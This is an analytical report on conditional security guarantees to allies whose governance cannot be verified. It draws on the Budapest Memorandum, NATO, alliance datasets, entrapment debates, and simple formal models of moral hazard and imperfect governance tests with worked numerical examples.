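# Conditional security guarantees to partners whose governance cannot be verified

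## What a security guarantee promises and what it can depend on

A security guarantee is a promise to act, normally with military force, if someone attacks another party. The guarantor makes the promise, the partner receives it, and the adversary is the party whose attack it is meant to deter. Much of the academic literature calls the partner the ally or protégé. The United States is guarantor to Japan and South Korea, and the members of NATO, the alliance of North American and European states founded in 1949, guarantee one another.

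Every guarantor has to decide how far its promise depends on the partner's conduct. A promise that holds whatever the partner does gives the adversary a clear warning, but it also covers a partner that provokes conflicts or whose army murders civilians. A guarantor can avoid this by promising help only while the partner governs acceptably, but outsiders often have no way to tell whether it does. Most research on this problem comes from the study of military alliances, although an AI developer that commits to keep supplying a government with its models faces a version of it too.

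### Guarantees and assurances

Diplomats separate a guarantee from a security assurance, which commits a state only to restraint or consultation. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, defines an assurance by what a state will not do and a guarantee by what it will do. The standard example of an assurance is the Budapest Memorandum, a short text that Russia, Britain and the United States signed with Ukraine on 5 December 1994 in connection with Ukraine's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine had inherited what the Harvard researchers Budjeryn and Bunn describe as the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and to join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

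The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (United Nations, 1994) has six points, four of which are promises of restraint. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, to refrain from economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless such a member attacked alongside a nuclear power. They also promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and one of them, Russia, holds a veto in the Security Council.

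*Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from Stanford's CISAC, says that Ukraine asked for security guarantees but the Americans and the British would give only assurances. "Guarantee" implied a commitment to use military force, which the US Senate would probably not have approved. A speaker on a Brookings panel (2014) made the same distinction and named the NATO allies, Japan and South Korea as countries that have guarantees. The Ukrainian diplomat Borys Tarasyuk, in an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, said that Ukrainian has no equivalent pair of terms. The Ukrainian and Russian versions of the memorandum, which are as valid as the English one, use the word for "guarantees" in their titles.

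Russia broke most of its promises under the Budapest Memorandum in 2014, when it seized Crimea, backed separatists in eastern Ukraine and then sent in its own troops. In 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Britain and the United States did not breach the memorandum by staying out of the fighting, since they had never promised to fight. Their duty to go to the Security Council did not clearly apply either, because Russia used conventional weapons. *Friends and weapons* (Tanner) sorts security commitments from soft to hard and puts the memorandum at the soft end, beside pledges and joint statements. Agreements on arms and training are in the middle, and mutual defence treaties and permanently stationed troops are at the hard end. In the current talks on its security, Ukraine wants a harder commitment than the memorandum.

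### Open-ended, conditional and vague promises

Guarantees proper also differ in when they oblige members to fight. In *Constructing International Security*, the political scientist Benson classified 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members. Seventy-four, including the Soviet Union's 1948 alliance with Romania, were open-ended guarantees, in which members promised to defend each other no matter what. Another 139 were conditional, and required an ally to step in only if a state outside the alliance had started the conflict. The remaining 46 were vague, meaning that no member was automatically obliged to fight. In its 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan, for instance, the United States agreed to defend Taiwan, the Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". That wording left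 open whether it would fight for Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland.

Conditional promises make up a little over half of the total. The count covers only written terms, and a government may ignore a written condition or act on an unwritten one.

In all 139 conditional alliances, the guarantee depends on who started the fighting. This is a conduct condition, which concerns whether the partner did a particular thing, such as attack first. A governance condition concerns how the partner takes decisions, controls its armed forces and answers for abuses, and none of Benson's three categories is based on one. A guarantor applies a conduct condition once, after a war has begun, to an event that has already happened. Governance is ongoing and can deteriorate over years of peace, so a partner can fail a governance condition even when it has done nothing to provoke the adversary.

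Italy's neutrality in 1914 is the classic case of a state using a condition on its allies' conduct to avoid fighting for them. Italy had belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882. The treaty required all three to fight if two or more outside great powers attacked a member that had not directly provoked them. In late July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum without Italy's prior agreement, then declared war, and within a week Germany was at war with Russia and France. Italy declared neutrality in the first days of August, arguing that its allies had begun an aggressive war and that its obligation to help them had therefore never arisen.

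The argument was a respectable reading of the treaty, but it was also convenient for Italy. Its army was in poor shape, the British navy could threaten its long coastline, and many Italians wanted territory that Austria-Hungary held. In April 1915 Italy signed a secret treaty with Britain, France and Russia, and a month later it declared war on Austria-Hungary. The condition probably did not decide Italy's choice, but it allowed a reluctant guarantor to stay out without openly breaking its word, although many people in Vienna and Berlin still called it treachery.

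### Governance, and the hard case of NATO

Three questions about a partner's governance capture most of what concerns a guarantor: who decides on the use of force, who can stop them, and who answers for abuse. A president who can order a cross-border raid alone is a greater risk than one who needs the approval of the cabinet and parliament. A court or legislature with the power to halt an operation is a check only if the officers obey it. If soldiers who kill prisoners are never prosecuted, the guarantor's weapons and money support the killing. "Governance" can also cover problems such as corrupt customs officers or bad schools, but this definition excludes them.

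NATO comes closest among the major alliances to having a governance condition, though only a partial one. In the preamble to the *North Atlantic Treaty*, the members declare their determination to safeguard "democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law". Article 10 lets them invite, by unanimous agreement, any European state "in a position to further the principles of this Treaty". In a 1995 study of enlargement, NATO said it expected candidates to conform to those democratic principles, settle ethnic and border disputes peacefully, and have established "appropriate democratic and civilian control of their defence force". This last expectation comes close to addressing who decides on force and who can stop them.

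All of this applies at admission. The same study ruled out any "second tier" guarantee for new members, so a state that joins receives the full guarantee. Under Article 5 an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each ally will assist with "such action as it deems necessary". That phrase gives each ally some discretion over how it helps, but does not make the help depend on the victim's form of government.

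The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for removing a member that stops being a democracy. The only exit it provides is Article 13, which lets a member leave voluntarily on a year's notice. The point came up again in April 2026, after reports that the Pentagon was considering ways to punish Spain for refusing the use of its bases and airspace in the war with Iran. A NATO official told the Kyiv Independent that the treaty provides for neither suspension nor expulsion (*Trump cannot expel NATO members over Iran stance, alliance official says*).

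Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?*, published when a Turkish military operation in Syria had alarmed the allies, argues that the other members could declare Turkey in "material breach" and suspend or end their treaty relationship with it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* (2023) explains that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if a state violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose and the other parties agree unanimously. This looks hard to use against a governance failure, since one friendly ally could block it. The North Atlantic Treaty's words on democracy are also in its preamble, and the nearest operative clause, Article 2, has members contribute to peaceful relations by "strengthening their free institutions", which is loose enough for most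 governments to claim they are doing it.

NATO has had undemocratic members before. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found the alliance in 1949. Greece was under a military junta from 1967 to 1974, and in Turkey the army forced out governments in 1960 and 1971. *How to Deal with Authoritarianism Inside NATO* (Samp 2017) recounts how Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands pressed the alliance to condemn the Portuguese and Greek regimes, and how the United States, Britain and West Germany mostly blocked them to preserve unity and access to bases. Some Danish and Dutch politicians suggested that their own countries should leave instead, and voluntary withdrawal under Article 13 was the only exit the treaty offered.

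### What "cannot be verified" can mean

People who say that outsiders cannot verify a partner's governance may have any of three difficulties in mind, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the partner hides the facts, or nobody can collect them. The real chain of command may run through a president's brother rather than the defence ministry, or killings in a closed military zone may go unreported. Conduct conditions have the same problem. Benson points out that skirmishes around Quemoy and the other offshore islands in the 1950s were so frequent and scattered that the United States would have struggled to establish who started any one of them. Inspectors, satellites or better intelligence can help, at least in principle.

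More information does not help when everyone can see the facts but disagrees about what they amount to. NATO's 1995 study on enlargement sets "no fixed or rigid list of criteria", and the allies decide case by case. A candidate might have a civilian defence minister who is a recently retired general, and a parliament that approves the military budget without seeing the details. Whether that is "appropriate" civilian control is a matter of judgement, and an ally that wants the candidate to join will judge leniently. Similarly, the Austrian ultimatum of 1914 was public, but governments disagreed about whether Austria-Hungary had provoked a war or responded to the murder of its heir. An agreed standard helps in such cases if it is fixed before anyone knows whom it will favour.

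A third difficulty is that a partner's governance may be visible and acceptable at entry but change later. When Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952, Turkey was a democracy and observers considered Greece a fledgling one, according to the Journal of Democracy. An accurate inspection that year would not have revealed Greece's 1967 military coup. For a promise meant to last decades, this may be the most serious of the three difficulties, because a better test at entry would not solve it. The guarantor has to keep testing the partner's governance and needs a way to respond if it changes.

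### Moral hazard, entrapment and abandonment

Guarantors take on these difficulties because a promise of protection can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, may take less care. Similarly, a partner that expects help may provoke the adversary or refuse a compromise it would have accepted alone. Researchers have used formal models to work out when this happens and how strong the effect is.

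A guarantor risks entrapment, which means being pulled into a partner's war that it does not want. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) uses a fairly demanding definition, under which the war must be reckless, offensive in substance even if the partner calls it defence, and plainly against the interests of the state that gets dragged in. The partner fears abandonment, which means being left without the promised help. Rubin's examples include Armenia, whose five fellow members of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization gave it no military assistance in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan. The same refusal to fight can be seen as avoiding entrapment or as abandoning an ally. When Italy stayed out of the war in 1914, Rome thought it had escaped entrapment, while Vienna thought Italy had abandoned its allies.

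*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) describes how reducing the risk of entrapment can increase the risk of abandonment, and vice versa. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum. A guarantor that worries about entrapment can decline to back the partner's claims or leave its own intentions unclear. The partner then has reason to doubt that help will come, and it may make terms with the adversary or look for another protector. A guarantor that worries more about losing the partner can support it firmly in every dispute, but this may make the partner more intransigent. In Snyder's account, a weak, ambiguous commitment gives the guarantor more bargaining power over its partner, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary. The guarantor is trying to use largely the same statements to restrain the partner without alienating it and to deter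 the adversary without provoking it.

Rubin's assumption that any fall in one risk automatically raises the other seems too strong. Snyder himself argued that the dilemma is most severe in a system of several great powers, such as Europe before 1914, where allies could plausibly change sides. It was much milder in the Cold War, when the West European states' own security tied them to the United States. A guarantor can keep more distance from a partner that has nowhere else to go.

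A conduct condition withdraws protection only in wars that the partner starts, so a partner that does not plan to start one loses little by accepting it, provided the guarantor can tell who attacked whom. A governance condition can withdraw protection in any war, including an unprovoked invasion, so it gives even a peaceful partner a reason to fear abandonment.

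## What an open-ended guarantee does to the adversary and to the partner

A partner with an open-ended guarantee can resist demands that it would meet if it were alone. Writers on alliances have usually treated this as a drawback that the guarantor accepts in order to deter the adversary. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that the partner's extra willingness to fight can itself deter the adversary. They use a short formal game, most of which needs only school algebra.

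### The crisis game

An adversary and a partner dispute something worth 1, and the partner holds all of it at the start. The adversary moves first and either leaves things as they are or makes a threat. If threatened, the partner either yields part of what it holds or fights.

| Outcome | Adversary gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 1 |
| Threat, and the partner yields | x | 1 − x |
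| Threat, and the partner fights | p − k | 1 − p − c + θ |

The stake x is the share that a yielding partner hands over. If there is a war, the adversary wins with probability p and bears a cost k. The partner's cost of war is c. The partner knows c when the crisis comes, but the adversary knows only how likely each value is. θ (theta) is the aid the guarantor has promised if the partner has to fight. In the basic version of the game, this aid offsets the partner's costs but does not help it win. Everyone believes the promise, so no one worries about abandonment. In the original model, two threatened states promise aid to each other, so each is the other's guarantor.

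The partner fights if war is worth more to it than yielding, that is, if 1 − p − c + θ is greater than 1 − x. Rearranging gives the rule that it fights when

c < x − p + θ.

Without aid, the partner fights only if its war cost is below x − p, the difference between what it would lose by yielding and what it would lose on average by fighting. Every unit of promised aid raises that limit by one unit. This is textbook moral hazard, since the partner fights some wars only because someone else pays for part of them.

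The adversary can do the same calculation. If F is the chance that the partner will fight, a threat is worth F(p − k) + (1 − F)x to the adversary, which will make one only if this total is above zero. A threat that meets no resistance always benefits the adversary. Deterrence therefore requires both that the partner is likely to fight and that the adversary expects fighting to leave it worse off (p < k). The guarantor's aid can make the partner likely to fight, but in the basic game it does not change p or k.

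### A worked example

Suppose that the partner's war cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that the stake x is 0.6, and that the adversary has a 40% chance of winning a war. The table compares an adversary whose war cost is 0.5 with one whose war cost is 0.3.

| Aid promised (θ) | Chance the partner fights if threatened | Value of a threat, k = 0.5 | Chance of war, k = 0.5 | Value of a threat, k = 0.3 | Chance of war, k = 0.3 |
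|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.46 | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 90% | −0.03 | 0 | 0.15 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |

With a war cost of 0.5, the adversary loses 0.1 on average whenever it has to fight. An unaided partner fights only if its own cost is below 0.2, which happens 20% of the time. The adversary therefore gains 0.6 in 80% of crises and loses 0.1 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.46. Each extra 0.1 of aid reduces that average by 0.07, so it reaches zero when aid is about 0.657. Above that level, the adversary makes no threats, so there is no war and the guarantor never has to provide the aid. The partner keeps the full 1 instead of the 0.42 it could expect on its own.

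With aid of 0.6, just below the threshold, the adversary still finds a threat slightly worthwhile, but the partner now fights 80% of the time, so the guarantee has quadrupled the risk of war. A guarantor facing an adversary of this kind should promise either enough aid to deter it or none. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay prove that two states that could both be protected in this way would never agree on an amount below the threshold, because the giver loses nothing by raising the promise to a level that deters.

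With a war cost of 0.3, the adversary gains 0.1 on average even when the partner is certain to fight, so it always makes the threat. No amount of aid deters it, and the guarantee only turns concessions into wars. A partner whose war cost is 0.4 would yield if it were alone, and keep 0.4. With aid of 0.3, it fights instead and gets 0.5 on average. The partner gains 0.1 and the guarantor loses 0.3, so together they are worse off by 0.2. In the model, two states that both face such an adversary would not sign an alliance, because the aid takes more from the state that gives it than it adds to the state that receives it.

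Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay find that the two states still form an alliance when aid could protect only one of them. The protectable state needs its ally's promise of help. Once that promise is made, nobody will attack, so the ally never has to act on it. In return, the protectable state promises to help in the ally's wars, which will happen. A government can thus knowingly accept a partner's moral hazard in exchange for its own safety.

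Real guarantors also send troops, which affects who wins. An extension of the model allows for this and shows that troops can make deterrence possible where money could not. Suppose the guarantor's army cuts the adversary's chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.2. An adversary with a war cost of 0.3 now expects to lose 0.1 by fighting. It may still make the threat, because a partner with the same costs as before fights only 40% of the time. To deter the adversary, the guarantor would also have to cover about 0.46 of the partner's costs.

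Moral hazard can therefore either produce peace or only cause more wars, depending mostly on the adversary. A guarantor needs to know whether the adversary would rather accept the status quo than fight a partner that is sure to resist. That may be hard to judge, and overconfident adversaries are a particular problem because they act on their own estimate of their chances of winning.

The game also leaves out the danger that guarantors complain about most, which is that the partner will start a crisis. Only the adversary can do so in the game, so a promise to protect the partner whatever it does works the same as a promise to protect it only if it is attacked. Researchers have used the historical record to examine whether the difference matters.

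### What adversaries have done

Most of this research counts militarized disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists the cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, so a "dispute" can be as minor as an ultimatum or a naval demonstration.

Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* uses disputes between 1816 and 2000 to compare kinds of alliance treaty. It separates deterrent alliances, which aim to stop an adversary from changing the status quo, from compellent ones, which aim to force a change. Deterrent alliances can be conditional (triggered by an outsider's attack or other hostile act), open-ended, or vague.

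Britain's treaty with Poland of 25 August 1939 had no firm trigger. It covered German actions that threatened either country's independence "directly or indirectly", if the threatened country considered it vital to resist by force. Poland could therefore have fired first and still claimed British help. Benson still treats such treaties as limited, because they do not cover an ally that attacks to change the status quo. The Pact of Steel, signed the same year, had no limit, because Germany and Italy each promised to support the other with all its forces in any war, whoever began it.

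Treaties with a trigger had a small deterrent effect. In an average year, the chance that a given state would start a dispute with another was 0.63% if the target had no alliance and 0.52% if it had such a treaty, a fall of 18%. The effect was larger for weak states with a powerful guarantor, whose risk of a violent dispute fell by 39%. But states with deterrent treaties that had no trigger were 25% more likely to become targets, and a major power with such a promise from another major power was 174% more likely to face a violent dispute.

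The crisis game cannot explain that rise, since more aid never makes a threat more attractive to the adversary in the game. Benson suggests two explanations. One is that governments sign their broadest promises because they already expect an attack, as Britain did a week before Germany invaded Poland. The other draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that an enemy who expects you to strike first has more reason to attack quickly. A treaty that supports pre-emption could create that expectation. The figures cannot separate the two explanations, and the timing of the Anglo-Polish treaty is a reason not to read the 25% as the harm done by open-ended promises. The same caution applies to the 18%, since governments choose whom to protect and on what terms.

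### What partners have done

*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) is the most direct test of whether guarantees embolden partners. It covers pairs of states that were neighbours, were separated by no more than 400 miles of water, or included a major power. Each pair appears twice for every year from 1816 to 2000, once for each state's behaviour towards the other. In 2,199 of the 188,326 observations, the state whose behaviour was recorded started a dispute with the other.

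Benson, Bentley and Ray expected a guarantee to embolden only states that wanted something from the adversary. They therefore separated "revisionist" states, which had publicly called for a change in territory, regime or policy, from the rest. They called a deterrent treaty "unconditional" if it had no trigger. They excluded states that also had a compellent alliance against the same target.

| | Started a dispute, with an unconditional pact | Started a dispute, without one |
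|---|---|---|
| Revisionist states | 109 of 159 (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) |
| Other states | 21 of 10,294 (0.2%) | 564 of 174,806 (0.3%) |

In the top row, revisionist states with an unconditional pact started disputes far more often than those without one, which looks like moral hazard. Among other states, such a pact seems to have made little difference.

The study then used a logistic regression, a model of how each factor multiplies the odds of an event. It took account of whether both states were democracies, whether they were neighbours, how evenly matched they were, how similar their alliances were, and how long they had been at peace. Compared with a state that was neither revisionist nor allied, the estimated effect on the probability of starting a dispute was 0.3218 for a revisionist state with an unconditional pact and 0.3192 for one with a conditional pact. On these figures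 the condition hardly matters. The pact hardly matters either, because a revisionist state with no pact already has a predicted probability of 0.3213. An unconditional pact raises this to 0.3249 and a conditional one to 0.3223, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's description of the moral hazard effect as "dramatic".

However, the small differences appear to come from an arithmetic mistake. The figure of 0.3218 is the sum of three changes in probability: 0.3182 for being revisionist, 0.0043 for being revisionist with an unconditional pact, and −0.0007 for the pact itself. The paper calculates each change for an average pair of states, whose chance of a dispute is about 0.3% a year. In a logistic model, such changes cannot be added together, because the same shift in the odds changes a tiny probability much less than a mid-range one. The regression coefficients imply that an unconditional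 pact multiplies a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute by about 1.9, and a conditional pact by about 1.1. These would raise a 32% chance to roughly 47% and 35% respectively. The regression thus supports the argument better than the paper's table of probabilities does, although the paper does not report a test of whether the gap between the two kinds of pact could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is how they identified revisionist states. The label comes from the Correlates of War data, which record only disputes. A state that resented its neighbour for thirty years without threatening it would not appear there. So a state could apparently count as revisionist towards another mainly in years when the two were already in a dispute. This would explain why revisionist states started a dispute in half of their observations, compared with 0.3% for all other states. It would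 also explain why the regression's measure of fit is 0.123 with only the standard controls and the alliance types, but 0.487 with only revisionism and unconditional pacts.

If so, the comparison between 69% and 49% is largely about which side moved first once a dispute existed, and it could be biased in either direction. It would make pacts look more dangerous than they are because it would miss every case in which a guarantor talked a resentful partner out of acting. But if pacts led to more disputes overall, it would also miss some of that harm, because the extra disputes would add to both the number of revisionist cases and the number of disputes started.

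We can avoid the problem by ignoring revisionism and adding the two rows of the table together. States with an unconditional pact started disputes in 130 of 10,453 observations, or 1.2%, and states without one in 2,069 of 177,873, also 1.2%. There is also no significant effect in the regression without revisionism. So there is no good evidence that open-ended deterrent pacts make the average partner more aggressive. They may well embolden partners that already want to change something, but the support for this comes from 159 observations and a doubtful label. Small groups of cases can change results in this field. When Benson rechecked an older finding that offensive alliances lead to conflict, dropping 215 of 69,730 observations made it statistically insignificant.

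The evidence is stronger for promises like the Pact of Steel. In *Unpacking Alliances*, a state with an unlimited compellent alliance had a 2.2% yearly chance of starting a dispute, about three and a half times the 0.63% chance for a state without one. Only 33 of the 319 commitments were of this kind. Governments that want to change the status quo by force presumably look for allies who will help, so part of the difference must reflect their plans and not the treaty.

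Counting disputes also leaves out the partner that never threatens anyone but refuses every compromise. Some formal work suggests that a guarantee is more likely to make a partner uncompromising than threatening. In a 2009 model by the political scientist Amy Yuen, which Benson, Bentley and Ray discuss, protected states often bargain harder, though they may also make a small concession to avoid a war even when a protector is ready to fight for them.

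### How often partners drag guarantors into war

Tongfi Kim argued in a 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, that a bolder partner rarely pulls its guarantor into a war. Kim uses "entanglement" for any case in which an alliance draws a state into a conflict, and "entrapment" for the narrower case in which the ally behaved aggressively. In Kim's account, guarantors anticipate this danger and write their treaties to exclude it. A partner that knows it will have to fight alone if it starts a war has little reason to start one.

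*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015) examines American conflicts since 1948, a period in which the United States acquired more than 60 allies, and finds five possible cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, Beckley finds other motives for American involvement or limits that American leaders had put on their support. In at least four cases, allies held the United States back, and in seven it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. Beckley argues that American leaders kept the risk low by putting loopholes in treaties, avoiding burdensome obligations, and having enough allies that their demands pulled in different directions.

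The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2016) was not convinced. In *Article Review 52*, she notes that Beckley closely examined only the 18 disputes that made up those five episodes and treated the other 170 as cases of ordinary national interest. The Korean War is among the 170, yet American officials argued at the time that failing to defend South Korea would damage their alliances in Europe. Beckley treats such worries about credibility as self-inflicted, but Lind considers them the way entanglement works, because leaders come to see keeping their promises as a national interest. She also doubts that a list of exceptions that includes Vietnam is reassuring.

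On Korea and Vietnam, Lind's argument seems stronger. But worries about credibility are a different problem from moral hazard. If Washington fought in Korea partly to reassure its European allies, it did so without any of them having acted recklessly, so stricter conditions on their behaviour would have made no difference. Lind also points out that Beckley's method works against his own case in one respect, because a study of American disputes leaves out allies' wars that the United States avoided altogether.

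If the sceptics are right that entrapment is rare because guarantors limit what they promise, we can infer little from its rarity about how a partner would behave under an unlimited promise, and it is evidence in favour of setting limits. Russia relied on such a limit when it stayed out of Armenia's 2020 war with Azerbaijan, arguing that its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory and that the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh.

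Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, accepts that written conditions of this kind can protect a guarantor, but notes that many security relationships have no treaty. A guarantor that trains and arms a partner informally has no agreed point at which its support ends, though it may think it has made no commitment. The partner can then draw it in by small steps, each of which makes it more embarrassing to stop.

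Onea's example is the Crimean War. In 1853 Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. Britain wanted the empire to survive but, on Onea's reading, would not at first have fought over the issues in dispute. The Ottoman government deliberately put itself in danger of defeat and made it politically damaging at home for British ministers to back down. Britain intervened in January 1854 and signed a formal alliance only in March, after the fighting had started. The Ottomans set out to obtain help rather than assuming it would come, so this was not moral hazard. Onea thinks the strategy works best when the arrangement is informal and the partner holds something the guarantor cannot let a rival have, such as a strategic strait. This is a single case, but it illustrates that a guarantor does not make its support conditional merely by leaving the terms unstated.

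A guarantor can also endanger its partner. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), drawing on Kim, describe how Japan in the late 1950s feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. The security treaty gave Tokyo no way to influence what the United States did.

The written conditions in this debate all depend on events in a conflict, such as who attacked first, and not on how the partner is governed. The 18% fall in disputes and the rarity of entrapment are therefore evidence about conditions on conduct. Neither Benson's data nor Beckley's can show whether a condition on governance would deter the adversary as well or restrain the partner as much.

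## When a condition is worth attaching if the test makes mistakes

Without data on governance conditions, we can only reason about their effects from assumptions. Benson (2012), in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, says that the kind of promise a guarantor chooses depends partly on how observable the parties' actions in war are. Governance is usually harder to observe than an attack, and any test of it will sometimes fail a well-governed partner and pass a badly governed one. The small model below is this report's own and uses invented numbers to illustrate the harm those mistakes do.

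### What the test is worth to the guarantor

Suppose that a partner is well governed with probability π (pi). Guaranteeing a well-governed partner is worth B to the guarantor, guaranteeing a badly governed one costs it L, and giving no guarantee is worth 0. An open-ended guarantee covers both kinds of partner, so its expected value is

πB − (1 − π)L.

A conditional guarantee covers only partners that pass the test. If well-governed partners pass at the rate s and badly governed ones at the false-pass rate f, its expected value is

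πsB − (1 − π)fL.

Let π = 0.7, B = 10 and L = 15. The open-ended guarantee is then worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. A good test, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, raises this to 6.3 − 1.8 = 4.5. A poor test, with s = 0.7 and f = 0.6, gives 4.9 − 2.7 = 2.2, so the guarantor would do better without a test.

The condition beats an open-ended guarantee when (1 − π)(1 − f)L is greater than π(1 − s)B, that is, when the guarantor saves more by turning away badly governed partners than it loses by turning away well-governed ones. With the good test, the guarantor saves 2.7 and loses 0.7. With the poor test, it saves 1.8 and loses 2.1, so only the good test justifies the condition. At these values of B and L, a guarantee is worth giving to any partner with a better than 60% chance of being well governed. Of the partners that fail the poor test, 64% are well governed, so the guarantor would still want to protect them.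 Of those that fail the good test, only 28% are well governed.

The answer also depends on what the guarantor believed before the test.

| Chance that the partner is well governed (π) | Open-ended | Conditional, good test | Conditional, poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
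| 0.95 | 8.75 | 8.25 | 6.2 |

A guarantor that has the good test should use it when π is between 0.4 and 0.9. It should refuse to guarantee the partner when π is lower and give an open-ended guarantee when π is higher, because then most partners that failed even a good test would have deserved to pass. The poor test is worth using only when π is between about 0.56 and 0.67. At π = 0.7 the good test adds 2.0 to the value of the guarantee, so the guarantor should pay no more than that for it.

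These figures assume that the guarantor knows all five quantities, that the partner's governance is fixed, and that failing a well-governed partner does no harm beyond the loss of B. The first assumption is optimistic, because a guarantor that cannot verify its partner's governance will also have trouble estimating s and f.

### The partner's incentive to govern well

A partner's rulers may be able to choose how they govern. Suppose that they value the guarantee at V and gain g from misrule, perhaps by stealing from the defence budget or keeping an army that answers only to the president. If they govern well, they can expect sV. If they govern badly, they can expect fV + g. They therefore govern well when

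V(s − f) ≥ g.

With V at 10, the good test discourages misrule worth up to 5 to the rulers, and the poor test only misrule worth up to 1. Discouraging misrule worth 3 would take a guarantee worth 6 to them under the good test and 30 under the poor one. If s and f were one percentage point apart, the guarantee would have to be worth 300, and if they were equal, no guarantee would be large enough. An open-ended guarantee is equivalent to a test that everyone passes, so it gives the rulers no reason to govern well.

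A larger guarantee is therefore a weak substitute for a better test. V is limited because rulers cannot value protection at more than they would lose without it. In the crisis game, more aid also made the partner more willing to fight.

Economists use the same inequality to study crime. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, trace it to a 1986 article by Png. In their version, a person obeys the law if the punishment divided by the gain from the crime exceeds 1/(1 − the sum of the two error rates), where the errors are punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty. If the punishment is losing the guarantee, this is the condition above, and an equal increase in either error rate weakens the incentive to comply by the same amount.

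Wrongful failures and wrongful passes do equal damage to a partner's incentive to govern well only if its government is indifferent to risk. A well-governed partner that wrongly fails has neither the guarantee nor the gains from misrule, while a badly governed one that wrongly passes has both. A risk-averse government would fear the first outcome more than it would value the second, so wrongful failures weaken its incentive more. A small state with a dangerous neighbour is probably risk-averse in this way. The guarantor in the example also has reason to care more about wrongful failures, because raising s (the chance that a well-governed partner passes) by ten points adds 0.7 to the value of its guarantee, while cutting f (the chance that a badly governed one passes) by ten points adds only 0.45.

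Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on students at the University of Milan-Bicocca, who could take €10 from a stranger at the risk of a €10 fine. In the first experiment, with 48 students, 29% stole when every thief and no honest student was fined. When a quarter of thieves escaped and a quarter of honest students were fined, 77% stole. In a second experiment, with 144 students, 75% stole when half of the thieves escaped, and 92% stole when every thief and half of the honest students were fined. The difference between those two rates disappeared once the experimenters adjusted the students' starting money to allow for risk aversion. The design exaggerates how fragile deterrence is, because the fine only equalled the gain, so any error made theft profitable on average. A guarantee worth several times the gain from misrule would leave more room for mistakes.

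Rizzolli and Stanca also report an objection by the economist Henrik Lando. He argues that wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence when the court is mistaken about who committed a crime, because a person can be convicted of someone else's crime whether or not they commit one of their own. A governance test can be wrong in the same way, for instance if a government is blamed for killings by a militia it does not control. Good and bad governments can both fail because of such a mistake, so it narrows the gap between s and f by less than it lowers s.

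The law professors Baker and Malani point out that more accurate courts cost more to run, and the same is true of governance tests.

### How mistakes affect the adversary

In the crisis game, where promised aid was certain to arrive, an adversary with a war cost of 0.5 stopped making threats once the guarantor promised aid of about 0.657. If the guarantor instead applies its test after the fighting starts, a well-governed partner expects help only with probability s, so a promise of θ is worth sθ to it when it decides whether to fight. To stop the threats, the guarantor then has to promise 0.657/s, which is about 0.73 with the good test and 0.94 with the poor one.

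This step assumes that the partner is indifferent to risk and that the adversary knows the partner is well governed. A badly governed partner has only an f chance of getting help, so if the adversary thinks there is a 30% chance that the partner is badly governed, the promise has to rise to about 0.88 with the good test and 0.98 with the poor one.

The guarantor could test its partners in peacetime and publish the results. A partner that passed would then be sure of help, and 0.657 would be enough again. But a partner that failed would have no protection, and the adversary would know which partners had failed. In the crisis game, a threat against an unaided partner is worth 0.46 to the adversary. At π = 0.7, the good test fails 25% of partners, and 7% of all partners are well governed ones that failed by mistake. The poor test fails 33% of partners, and 21% of all partners are well governed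 ones that failed by mistake.

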